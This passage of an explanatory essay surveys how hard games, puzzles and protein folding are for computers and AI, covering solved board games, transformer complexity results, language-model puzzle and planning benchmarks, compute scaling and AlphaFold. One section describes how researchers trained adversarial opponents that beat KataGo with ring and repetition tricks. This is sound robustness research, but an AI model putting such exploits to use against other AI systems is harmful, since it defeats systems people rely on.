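| 9 × 9 | 2.7 × 10³⁴ | 912,352 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10 × 10 | 1.2 × 10⁴³ | 5,821,097,789 | 1 × 10¹⁷ (extrapolated) |

The positions and solver calls are from Pawlewicz and Hayward, and the training figures are calculated from Jones's fitted curve. The last two columns use different units, since each solver call at 10 × 10 took about a fortieth of a second, but their growth rates can be compared. From 7 × 7 to 10 × 10, each one-step increase in board size multiplied the number of solver calls by about 440 on average and the training compute by seven. If the number of calls kept growing at that rate, a proof for 19 × 19 would take about 4 × 10³³ calls. Even if each call were a single operation, all the world's AI chips would need about 7,000 years to complete the proof.

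The solver examines a tiny fraction of the possible positions because it uses a lot of knowledge about Hex. If two stones of the same colour share two empty neighbouring cells, the opponent cannot separate them, because if the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other. The solver joins such links into longer chains and counts a position as won as soon as a chain connects the player's two sides of the board. When one player threatens to complete a chain, the solver considers only replies that interfere with it. It also ignores cells that can no longer affect the result. *Expected Work Search* (2024) presents a more general solver. To solve 6 × 6 Hex, it explored over 93 million positions without such knowledge and only 26 positions with some of it.

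Better methods and hardware have made a given Hex board much easier to solve. The University of Alberta's computer Hex research group needed almost two weeks to solve every 8 × 8 opening in 2009 and 30 hours a year later. But some single 9 × 9 openings still took about a month. The group finished solving the 9 × 9 board in 2012, and *Expected Work Search* still listed 10 × 10 as the state of the art in 2024.

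### Checkers and Othello

Games researchers distinguish several kinds of solution, defined in *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023). An ultra-weak solution proves the result of perfect play from the starting position but need not show how to achieve it. Nash's proof that the first player wins at Hex is an example. A weak solution also provides a strategy that achieves the result from the start with reasonable computing resources. A strong solution gives the result from every position that could arise.

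Checkers on the ordinary board has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues weakly solved the game, showing that perfect play leads to a draw. They worked backwards from finished games until they knew the result of every position with at most ten pieces. Their database held 39 trillion positions, according to IEEE Spectrum. They also searched forwards from 19 representative openings to connect the start of the game to known results, according to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*. The Kurzweil Library's *Checkers ‘solved’ after years of number crunching* (2007) puts the total at 10¹⁴ calculations over 18 years, or one for every five million positions.

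Othello has about 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa proved that it too is a draw, after searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, or one in seven billion. He used alpha-beta search, which stops examining a move once it finds a reply good enough to refute it. This method saves the most work when it tries the best reply first. Takizawa therefore used Edax, a strong Othello program, to estimate the outcome of almost three million positions with 50 empty squares. He then picked 2,587 whose predicted outcomes, if correct, would together prove a draw.

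To confirm those predictions, Edax had to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. A wrong estimate could have wasted time but not led to a false proof, because the program calculated each result exactly. Much of the work went into positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead, because such a judgement is usually reliable enough for playing but not for a proof.

Takizawa's program never loses from the starting position, but it does not guarantee a win when the opponent blunders. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) proposes a more useful kind of solution, which gives a best move in every position that can arise if at least one player has made no mistakes. The paper provides one for 6 × 6 Othello.

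Strong solutions exist only for smaller games. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) provides one for the standard Connect Four board. On a six-column board, going from six rows to eight raises the number of positions from 69 billion to 32 trillion, a factor of more than 20 per row. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) strongly solves a reduced version of the sliding-tile game 2048. Collapsi is small enough that a program can find a perfect move in about 0.4 milliseconds without storing any results (*Collapsi is strongly solved*, 2025).

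### Small Go boards

The largest Go boards that anyone has solved have 30 points, compared with 361 on a full board. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) solved several boards under a rule that forbids recreating any earlier position. Their program solved the 5 × 5 board in 16 minutes with six threads. The previous solver had taken more than five hours with six processes, though on a slower computer. Proving that Black wins by four points on the 5 × 6 board took their program about 19 hours on a machine with 192 threads.

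On boards with at least two rows, the work grows about tenfold for every two or three added points. Kharma and Schintke estimate that 6 × 6 would take about 50 days or more on the same machine. If the work grew tenfold for every three points up to 19 × 19, the full board would take about 10¹¹⁰ times as much work as 5 × 6.

The rule against repetition makes proofs hard to reuse. Two games can reach the same position by different routes, and a move that is legal in one may be illegal in the other because it recreates an earlier position. Earlier programs could safely reuse a result only if the set of past positions was also the same. Kharma and Schintke proved that a stored proof remains valid under simple conditions, mainly that the winner never has to create a position that has already occurred. The rule may still forbid some of the loser's moves, but that only leaves the loser with fewer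 options. This theorem reduced the work on a 3 × 7 board about 6,000-fold. At the growth rate they found, a saving of that size would allow for a board with roughly eight to eleven more points.

The solver also uses a small learned model to estimate who will win from 14 simple features, such as the number of stones each side has. It uses these estimates to order the moves it tries, which reduced the work about fivefold in tests. This is a modest example of the model-guided search that Hassabis proposes. Kharma and Schintke expect that a stronger model could reduce the work much further. As with QBF, however, even a perfect model could only identify the winner's best moves, and the proof would still have to cover exponentially many lines of play by the loser.

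Small changes in the rules can change the result. On a 4 × 7 board, Black captures everything and wins by 28 points under an older, simplified repetition rule, but wins by only 12 under the rule Kharma and Schintke used. They replayed the published best line for the older rule and found that, under their rule, White has a much better reply to Black's 25th move.

No one has solved chess or full-size Go, although programs play both far better than any human. Proofs that the generalized versions are intractable do not rule out a solution for one board size. Takizawa thinks chess may be the next major game to be weakly solved, but that solving it might take theoretical breakthroughs as well as more computing power.

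### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Because no one knows what perfect play in Go looks like, developers judge Go programs by their results against other players, which can hide serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. During training, the opponent played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, even though it plays badly enough to lose to human amateurs.

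The opponent lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring KataGo has formed. KataGo does not detect the danger in time. Human experts have learned this trick and used it without a computer's help to beat superhuman programs. The attack also worked against programs that were not used in the opponent's training.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. The new version resisted the original attack, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new opponents that beat it. One of them won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. Training this opponent took 6 per cent as much compute as training KataGo. It won by a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones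 and then cannot capture one back because the move would repeat an earlier position. The developer added examples of this to the training too, but another opponent used a larger ring to win 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues also tried two repairs of their own. In one, they alternately trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent as much compute as that version, beat it in 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. More search helped a great deal against this attacker, which won only 4 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. But the final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42 per cent when KataGo searched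 65,536.

The other repair replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers suspected that KataGo failed on large rings because its network processed the board too locally. The new program reached the level of top human players, but an attacker using rings beat it in 78 per cent of games. The researchers now think self-play training is a likely cause, because a program that only plays against itself may never reach the positions that expose its mistakes.

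Even novices can easily learn to defend against the ring attack, so the computational hardness of Go does not explain these losses. But the losses show that a program can beat every ordinary opponent and still be far from perfect. Jones's Hex networks could have similar weaknesses that MoHex did not expose. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a complete repair may be possible if researchers can find a wide enough variety of attacks with less compute.

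## Language models on puzzles and planning tasks of growing size

The Hex and Go programs each learn one game, and ordinary code carries out their search. A language model receives the rules of a puzzle as text, and unless it has tools, it must do any searching in writing. When researchers have given such models progressively larger puzzles, accuracy has often fallen from near 100 per cent to zero over a small range of sizes. Complexity theory limits what a model can do as puzzles grow indefinitely, but many of these failures occurred on puzzles that a simple program solves in a fraction of a second.

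### What a transformer can compute by writing tokens

Most leading language models are transformers, networks that read and write text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer writes its answer one token at a time, and it chooses each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Each layer can use all the earlier tokens. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results therefore place transformers that answer immediately in a small complexity class called TC⁰. If standard conjectures are true, such a transformer cannot decide, for maps of every size, whether a network of one-way streets contains a route from one place to another.

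A model can do more if it first writes out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. Each token records what the machine wrote and how it moved in one step. To find the current contents of a tape cell, the transformer looks back to the last token that recorded a change to it.

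In the other direction, an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input. This is polynomial in n if t is, so transformers that write polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in P.

Unless P equals PSPACE, a transformer that solves every instance of a PSPACE-hard problem, such as deciding quantified Boolean formulas, must generate a number of tokens that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the instance. If polynomially many tokens were enough, a computer could simulate the transformer and solve the problem in polynomial time. The same conclusion holds without any unproved assumption for generalized chess, which is EXPTIME-complete, because P is known to differ from EXPTIME.

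Like other worst-case results, this theorem does not rule out success on typical instances or on a particular board. It also idealizes the network slightly, and it shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that if each input size has its own network, about T tokens are enough to imitate any circuit of T gates. Such networks could therefore solve a PSPACE-complete problem with a manageable number of tokens if the problem had small circuits, which most theorists doubt.

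### Erasing notes saves memory but not time

A program that solves QBF by brute force stores only the current line of play, but a chain of thought records every line the model has tried. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, trained small transformers to mark where each subproblem begins and ends. When a subproblem is finished, a simple rule deletes the notes and keeps the answer. For formulas with 10 variables, this reduced the longest text the transformer had to hold from 151,661 tokens to 649. With their notes deleted this way, the transformers solved every tested formula of 3 to 10 variables. With an ordinary chain of thought, accuracy fell to 73 per cent at 10 variables, where a simple baseline scored 66 per cent.

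Erasing text does not reduce the number of tokens the transformer writes, but each token takes less computation because the transformer has less earlier text to process. If the total number of tokens doubles with each added variable, a formula with 20 variables would take about 155 million tokens.

The same trade-off holds in general. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a transformer that sees only its latest s tokens can solve exactly the problems that can be solved with about s memory, provided that s is at least the length of the input. A window of polynomial length is therefore enough for every problem in PSPACE. But the transformer in the proof writes about t × s tokens to carry out t steps of a computation, and every known algorithm for QBF takes exponentially many steps.

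Some newer language models start with a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, in any order. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that if these models cannot change a token once it is written, a text of length S is enough only for problems that take up to about S³ steps. If the model can also erase, insert and delete tokens, a text of polynomial length is enough for many NP-hard problems. A model with these abilities solved 99.28 per cent of Sudoku puzzles after training on 100 examples, while an ordinary model with five times as many parameters solved 87.18 per cent after training on 1.8 million.

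AI agents often summarize their notes when their context window fills up. *Position* (2026) proves that an agent doing this with a fixed-size window is no more powerful than a machine with constant memory, so it cannot solve arbitrarily large instances of a problem that requires more than constant memory. For quantified Boolean formulas (QBF), time is the tighter limit in practice, because the variable assignment being checked fits easily in a modern model's window.

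### Apple's puzzles and the replies

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reports the best-known experiment with puzzles of growing size. The researchers tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, blocks world, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line must swap sides, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, usually with up to 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move.

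Standard models did as well as reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, and sometimes better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds failed completely on the largest. On the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight discs. Claude almost always solved the puzzle with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Reasoning models also wrote shorter chains of thought as puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. They failed at about the same sizes even when the prompt included the method for solving the puzzle.

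In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the results reflected the experiment's design. A boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across, so some River Crossing tests were impossible, and the models scored zero on them. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to list the Tower of Hanoi moves for 12 discs but not 13. Lawsen also quoted a model that stopped early "to avoid making this too long". The blocks world prompt asked for the fewest moves, which is NP-hard to find, though the simulator accepted any valid answer.

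Shojaee and her co-authors then dropped the impossible cases and the largest Hanoi puzzles. They pointed out that models had already failed at River Crossing with three pairs. In the eight-disc Hanoi puzzle, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the model could run out of tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well below the token limit, but thinks models stop too soon because they underestimate how much they can write.

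Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested these explanations with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few Hanoi moves at a time, with each request starting where the last answer ended. The model still failed at around eight discs, so the length of the answer was not the only problem. Two copies of the model working together struggled from four discs and often moved discs back and forth without making progress. In River Crossing, by contrast, the model reliably moved 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, because very few sequences of moves solve them.

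### Long answers, slips and search

As a puzzle grows, accuracy can fall because the answer gets longer, the model has more chances to make a mistake, or it has more alternatives to search. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) similarly separates growth in solution length from the number of possible moves. A fall in accuracy is evidence about computational hardness only when it comes from having more alternatives to search.

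The Tower of Hanoi needs no search, but its solution grows exponentially, doubling in length with each added disc. A solver can move the smallest disc on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and make the only legal move with another disc on the turns between. Better reasoning cannot shorten the list of moves, so any limit on output will cut it off once there are enough discs.

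Errors also matter more as the answer gets longer. If a model gets each move wrong with probability p and never corrects itself, it completes L moves with probability (1 − p)ᴸ. To solve the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi half the time, it can make at most about one mistake in 370 moves. With 20 discs, the limit is about one in 1.5 million. Each added disc halves this maximum error rate, even though no single move gets harder. Extra checking can make errors this rare. In 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues completed a Hanoi puzzle of over a million moves without a mistake by asking a model for one move at a time and taking a vote among several answers.

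*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) measured slips almost in isolation. It uses Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete when boards can be any size, but the test uses only straight corridors of 5 to 100 squares with one box, where the player just has to keep walking the same way. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B all became unreliable when the solution took more than about 25 to 30 moves. They mostly miscounted the squares, and in long corridors they often repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens. Sokoban's computational hardness cannot explain these failures, because a corridor requires no search.

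On full Sokoban boards, a single push can trap a box for good, and the mistake may not matter until hundreds of moves later, so a solver must try alternatives. River Crossing also needs some search, but with five pairs there are at most 2,048 arrangements of people and boat, and a program can check them all almost instantly. A language model, however, would need about 100,000 tokens if it used 50 to describe and check each arrangement, which is more than the models in Apple's experiment could write.

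### Planning tests with stronger models

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, updated 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared language models with classical planners on much larger tasks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, using the settings of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each model received a formal description of the task, had one attempt and could not use tools. A separate program checked the plans, and any valid plan counted. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory per task. They included LAMA, a common baseline, and Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's track for finding any valid plan.

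| Domain and largest task | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: stack 477 blocks | 28 | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches to 284 children | 18 | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| Floortile: paint 899 tiles | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic: carry 470 passengers by lift | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Rovers: direct 29 planetary rovers | 34 | 31 | 14 | 16 |
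| Sokoban: push 78 boxes | 21 | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Spanner: collect 474 spanners and tighten nuts | 15 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport: deliver packages with 49 vehicles | 33 | 33 | 27 | 30 |
| Total out of 360 | 204 | 234 | 205 | 245 |
| Total with all names replaced by random strings | 204 | 234 | 152 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planners. GPT-3.5 had solved none and GPT-4.1 only 20. The newer models wrote some plans of several hundred steps, and one plan by GPT-5 had 1,729. These models can therefore plan more than a few dozen moves ahead. The corridor test may have been harder for language models partly because they had to count identical characters in a drawing, whereas each square has a name in a formal description.

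Replacing every name with random text makes no difference to a classical planner, but it reduced the number of tasks GPT-5 solved by a quarter and the number Gemini 3.1 Pro solved by 6 per cent. Gemini still recognized four of the domains, including Sokoban, from their structure. In the four it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total, so remembered examples cannot explain most of its success.

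In most of these domains, a simple rule always finds some plan. A lift can deliver passengers one at a time, and an agent can pick up every spanner before it needs one. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and built the stacks from there, which avoids most of the search. Sokoban has no such rule, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved only a third of its tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved just under half. The models did relatively worst on Rovers, where finding some plan is not hard in theory. LAMA's plans for Rovers ran to as many as 1,194 steps, so the models may have failed because of slips and the length of the output.

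Results on sliding puzzles can quickly go out of date. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking solved at most 30 per cent of 8-puzzles, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3 × 3 board. The other models did much worse, mainly because they made illegal moves. The 8-puzzle has only 181,440 reachable arrangements, and none is more than 31 moves from the solution.

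In October 2026, *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* reported a different test on sliding puzzles with obstacles. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each succeeded in all 960 attempts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 538, and in most of its failures it made only legal moves but did not reach the goal. Astra found the shortest solution in only 26.7 per cent of its attempts. On sliding puzzles of any size, finding some solution takes polynomial time, but finding the shortest is NP-hard.

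Tests of language models on Rush Hour, a PSPACE-complete puzzle in which the player frees a car from a crowded grid, have used very small instances. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) classes any puzzle that takes six or more moves as hard, while the hardest positions on the standard 6 × 6 board take about 50.

### When the model can run a solver

Lawsen asked several models to write a function that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. Nearly all the attempts were correct and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Listing the 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens. An ordinary computer can run the function in a fraction of a second. A function for 60 discs would be just as short, but would take 36 years to run at a billion moves a second.

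Shojaee and her co-authors excluded tools because they wanted to study how models reason, and a model could simply copy the puzzles' well-known solutions as code. That was sensible for their question, but a forecast of what AI systems can do has to include tools, because developers routinely provide them.

Running a program avoids the limit on tokens but not the limit on computation. If a model and its programs took polynomially many steps altogether, an ordinary computer could simulate both in polynomial time, so they still could not solve every QBF unless P equals PSPACE. But each step takes much less computation. A transformer that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs about 200 billion operations to write it. If a program does the same work in 20 operations, it can search 10 billion times as much with the same compute, enough for a brute-force search to handle about 33 more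 variables.

A model that passes its task to a planner can solve only what the planner can. Given a correct description of each Sokoban task, Scorpion Maidu would solve the same 22 of 45. The model could also try its own plan, or write a specialized solver, as Green and her co-authors' agents did for logical formulas. A program can quickly check any plan that is not too long, so these extra attempts can raise the number of solved tasks but not lower it.

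A model that uses a planner must also describe the task correctly. Monti and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a planner for the corridor puzzles and a correct set of rules, so it only had to describe each corridor. Its results improved modestly. In 320 runs it made only seven syntax errors, but it often got the corridor's length wrong, so the planner solved the wrong puzzle. Monti and colleagues also report an earlier study of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, in which OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 10 to 12 per cent alone and 43 per cent with an external planner.

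### How far more test-time compute helps

When a task requires no search, models need only slightly more test-time compute as it grows. In the corridor experiment, correct answers used about 30 to 50 more tokens for each extra square, depending on the model. Apple's researchers saw models write less as puzzles got harder, but Monti and colleagues did not.

GPT-5's results on logic puzzles show a steeper rise, followed by failure. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on five puzzles of each type at each level of difficulty. Many of these types, including the two below, are NP-complete when the grid can be any size.

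| Difficulty | Light Up: solved | Light Up: average tokens | Keen: solved | Keen: average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 5 of 5 | 1,657 | 5 of 5 | 2,319 |
| Easy | 5 of 5 | 7,587 | 5 of 5 | 5,098 |
| Normal | 5 of 5 | 16,346 | 5 of 5 | 13,840 |
| Hard | 0 of 5 | 29,066 | 0 of 5 | 40,030 |

On some other puzzle types, such as Galaxies, GPT-5 wrote far less at the hard level than at the normal level, and failed at both. Apple's researchers found a similar limit when they gave standard and reasoning models the same total number of tokens, spread over repeated attempts. More tokens helped on medium puzzles, but neither kind of model ever solved the largest ones.

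Correcting slips by repeating the whole task takes far more moves than correcting each one as it happens. If a model makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its moves, it completes 500 moves without one about once in 150 attempts, and 1,000 moves about once in 23,000. If it can detect and redo each wrong move at once, it needs about 505 moves for the first task and 1,010 for the second. But a legal move can still be a mistake, and in Sokoban, finding out whether a push was a mistake may require solving the rest of the puzzle.

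When the search grows exponentially with problem size, extra tokens let a model solve only slightly larger problems. With an ordinary chain of thought, the transformers trained for PENCIL needed about 150,000 tokens for a quantified Boolean formula (QBF) with 10 variables. If that number doubles with each added variable, a million tokens would be enough for 12 variables and a billion for 22.

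## Protein folding, quantum chemistry and weather

People who predict a protein's shape or tomorrow's temperature only need an answer accurate enough to use, so extra compute can be valuable even when a problem is too hard to solve exactly.

### What tenfold more compute has bought

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects decades of data from five fields. In each, compute had to grow exponentially for performance to improve at a steady rate.

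| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation that compute explains | Gain estimated from changes only | Variation that compute explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 93 Elo points | 3% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 209 Elo points | 24% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error 0.33 °F smaller | 94% | error 0.21 °F smaller | 37% |
| BP's search for offshore oil | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 22 percentage points | 18% |
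| Protein structure | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 7.5 points out of 100 | 95% |

The second and third columns compare the levels of compute and performance. Both rise over time, so a correlation between them can mislead, because other things also improved, such as algorithms and, for weather forecasts, satellites. The last two columns therefore show whether performance improved more when compute grew more. The estimated gains are smaller in every field except protein structure, and for forecasts four to seven days ahead the link is no longer statistically significant. Thompson and his co-authors point out that this test is strict, since developers may need years to make full use of a new machine.

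They rely more on experiments within each field. Before buying a bigger computer, for instance, the US weather service can let a forecast run for two hours instead of one and measure the improvement. Such tests are good evidence that compute helps, but the size of the gains remains uncertain. The oil figures come from one of the four companies the researchers meant to study. The protein figures rest on five models, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers the researchers checked reported their compute use.

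In an experiment that changed only the amount of compute, the Rosetta@home project, which uses volunteers' computers, ran the same program to calculate more candidate structures for each protein. Ten times as many calculations raised the score by 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100, according to the regression table in Thompson and colleagues, although their text gives larger figures. This is far below the 6.7 points in the historical trend, so much of that trend probably came from new methods that used the extra compute better.

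A steady gain for each tenfold increase in computing power is also weak evidence of a problem's complexity class. A chess program must examine a constant factor more positions for each further move it looks ahead, so its work grows exponentially with depth. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their length, width and height takes eight times as much computation, so its work grows polynomially with resolution. Both produce a similar line on the graph. The line also depends on how researchers measure success. In chess, 242 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by four, so a steady Elo gain for each tenfold increase means that the odds follow a power law. The line for weather cannot continue forever. The average error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, and if the line continued, about nine more tenfold increases would bring the error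 to zero.

### Why natural proteins are easier than the worst case

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a moderate-sized protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes. Yet many proteins fold within seconds, so they cannot be going through every possible shape.

Theorists often study folding with a simplified model, the hydrophobic-polar model. As *Thermodynamics of Protein Folding from Coarse-Grained Models' Perspectives* (2007) explains, each unit of the chain is either H, which avoids water, or P, which does not. The chain lies on a grid and may not cross itself. The best shape has the most pairs of H units that are neighbours on the grid but not along the chain. The chain H-P-P-H has no such pair if it is straight and one if it bends into a U. A chain of 100 units has about 10⁶⁷ possible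 shapes on a cubic grid, and finding the best shape for a given chain is NP-hard, even on a two-dimensional grid.

This result is about finding the exact minimum energy for every possible sequence, and real proteins may not do that. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), Aaronson tested a similar claim about soap films. Finding the shortest network of lines that connects a set of points is NP-hard, but according to computer science folklore, a soap film between pegs forms that network at once. Aaronson dipped two glass plates joined by pegs into soapy water. With three or four pegs the film usually formed the shortest network, but it did so less reliably with more pegs. It sometimes formed a longer network, and dipping the same pegs again could produce a different one. Like a rock caught in a crevice on a mountainside, a film can stop at a local minimum, where every small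 change would raise its energy.

Proteins could get stuck in the same way, but a protein that folded unpredictably would harm the organism that relied on it. Aaronson therefore thinks proteins probably evolved to avoid local minima. He sees no reason why a protein built to encode a hard logical formula should fold as quickly or reliably as natural ones. *Computational complexity of the landscape I* adds that random chains of amino acids generally do not settle into a single shape. In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram suggests that true energy minima are very rare throughout nature, and that systems end up wherever their dynamics take them.

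Physicists have also explained how a chain can fold without an exhaustive search. *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* (2026) notes that even a small energy penalty for unfavourable local arrangements reduces the estimated folding time to a realistic level. *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times* (Ivankov and Finkelstein, 2020) reviews a theory in which the main obstacle is the boundary between the folded and unfolded parts of the chain. The surface of a compact body of n units grows as n^(2/3), and so does the energy barrier.

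*A Firefly-Inspired Method for Protein Structure Prediction in Lattice Models* estimates the worst-case folding time at roughly e to the power of n^(2/3) nanoseconds, where n is the number of amino acids. This is about two seconds for 100 amino acids and about 900 years for 300, but long proteins usually consist of shorter sections that fold largely on their own. The time grows faster than any polynomial, but folding is still fast enough for cells at the protein sizes they use.

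*The Role of Chemistry* also raises the possibility that the success of machine learning on proteins is a sign that P equals NP, but concludes that it is more likely that real folding is not NP-complete. The second explanation fits the other evidence better. A program that predicts the structures of most natural proteins has solved only a selected set of instances.

### How AlphaFold predicts structures, and whether its success was predictable

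AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's structure from existing data instead of simulating how it folds. It compares the target sequence with related sequences from other organisms. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) reports that about 98 per cent of the pairs that vary together in this way are close in space. AlphaFold combines these clues with patterns learned from more than 100,000 structures that biologists had already measured. In a blind test that year, its median score was about 92 out of 100.

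This took little compute by current standards. The largest protein model in Thompson and colleagues' data used about 1.2 × 10²² operations, some 40,000 times fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who warns about the dangers of superintelligence, says people told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. He gives two reasons why they should have expected otherwise. The first is that cells fold proteins quickly, though no known physics would let them solve large worst-case instances of an NP-hard problem. The second is that evolution improves proteins through small mutations. If folding worked like a cryptographic hash function, in which any change to the input produces an unrelated output, each mutation would produce an unrelated shape, and evolution could not improve a protein gradually. The relation between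 sequence and shape must therefore have regularities, which a learning system might find.

Critics accept that natural proteins are not the worst case but dispute how much this shows. Small instances of an NP-hard problem can be quick to solve, so fast folding at ordinary lengths does not show how folding time grows with length. Evolution had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, so its success sets no useful upper limit on how much search it needed. It kept proteins from only a few thousand families of shapes, and the regularities may hold only within those families. On this view, AlphaFold's training supplies many precomputed hints for one restricted set of instances, and the program should fail outside that set.

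Protein design suggests that the easy region extends beyond the proteins that evolved. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues designed Top7, a 93-amino-acid protein with a shape not found in any known natural protein, and it folded almost exactly as they intended. A designer needs only one sequence that works, and can choose sequences whose folding is easy to predict. Yudkowsky's second reason therefore supports the claim that some new proteins can be designed, but not the claim that the shape of an arbitrary protein can be predicted.

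### What protein models still miss

Some proteins can switch between two very different shapes. For example, one part of the bacterial protein RfaH changes from a bundle of spirals to a sheet when RfaH binds to its targets. Lee and Porter estimate that 4 to 5 per cent of proteins switch folds in this way.

Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, generated over 280,000 structures with several versions of AlphaFold. For fold-switching proteins whose structures were probably in the training data, AlphaFold predicted both shapes 35 per cent of the time. It succeeded on one of seven proteins outside the training data.

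Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues had argued that AlphaFold could infer a protein's second shape from mutations. They sorted related sequences into clusters, and AlphaFold predicted one shape of RfaH from some clusters and the other shape from others. Lee and Porter tested this argument with CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 retrained without second shapes. They generated 1,200 structures from the 12 clusters that Wayment-Steele's group had highlighted, for RfaH and another protein, and none matched experiments. They conclude that AlphaFold had relied on memorized structures.

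CFold generalizes to some extent. It correctly predicted 57 per cent of second shapes across a broader set of proteins, mostly shapes that differ only moderately from the first, but it failed consistently on fold switchers.

Newer co-folding models predict the structure of a protein together with a drug or other molecule that binds to it. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) notes that these models sometimes leave a drug in its usual place even after mutations have disrupted the pocket that held it. *Pearl* (2025) reports similar errors in its own model and in the widely used Boltz-2. Both placed some drugs, including ones that act on a key protein of the COVID-19 virus, in pockets that were common in the training data. *Pearl* also warns that a prediction within two ångströms of the true position, a common standard of success, often misses interactions that affect a drug's strength.

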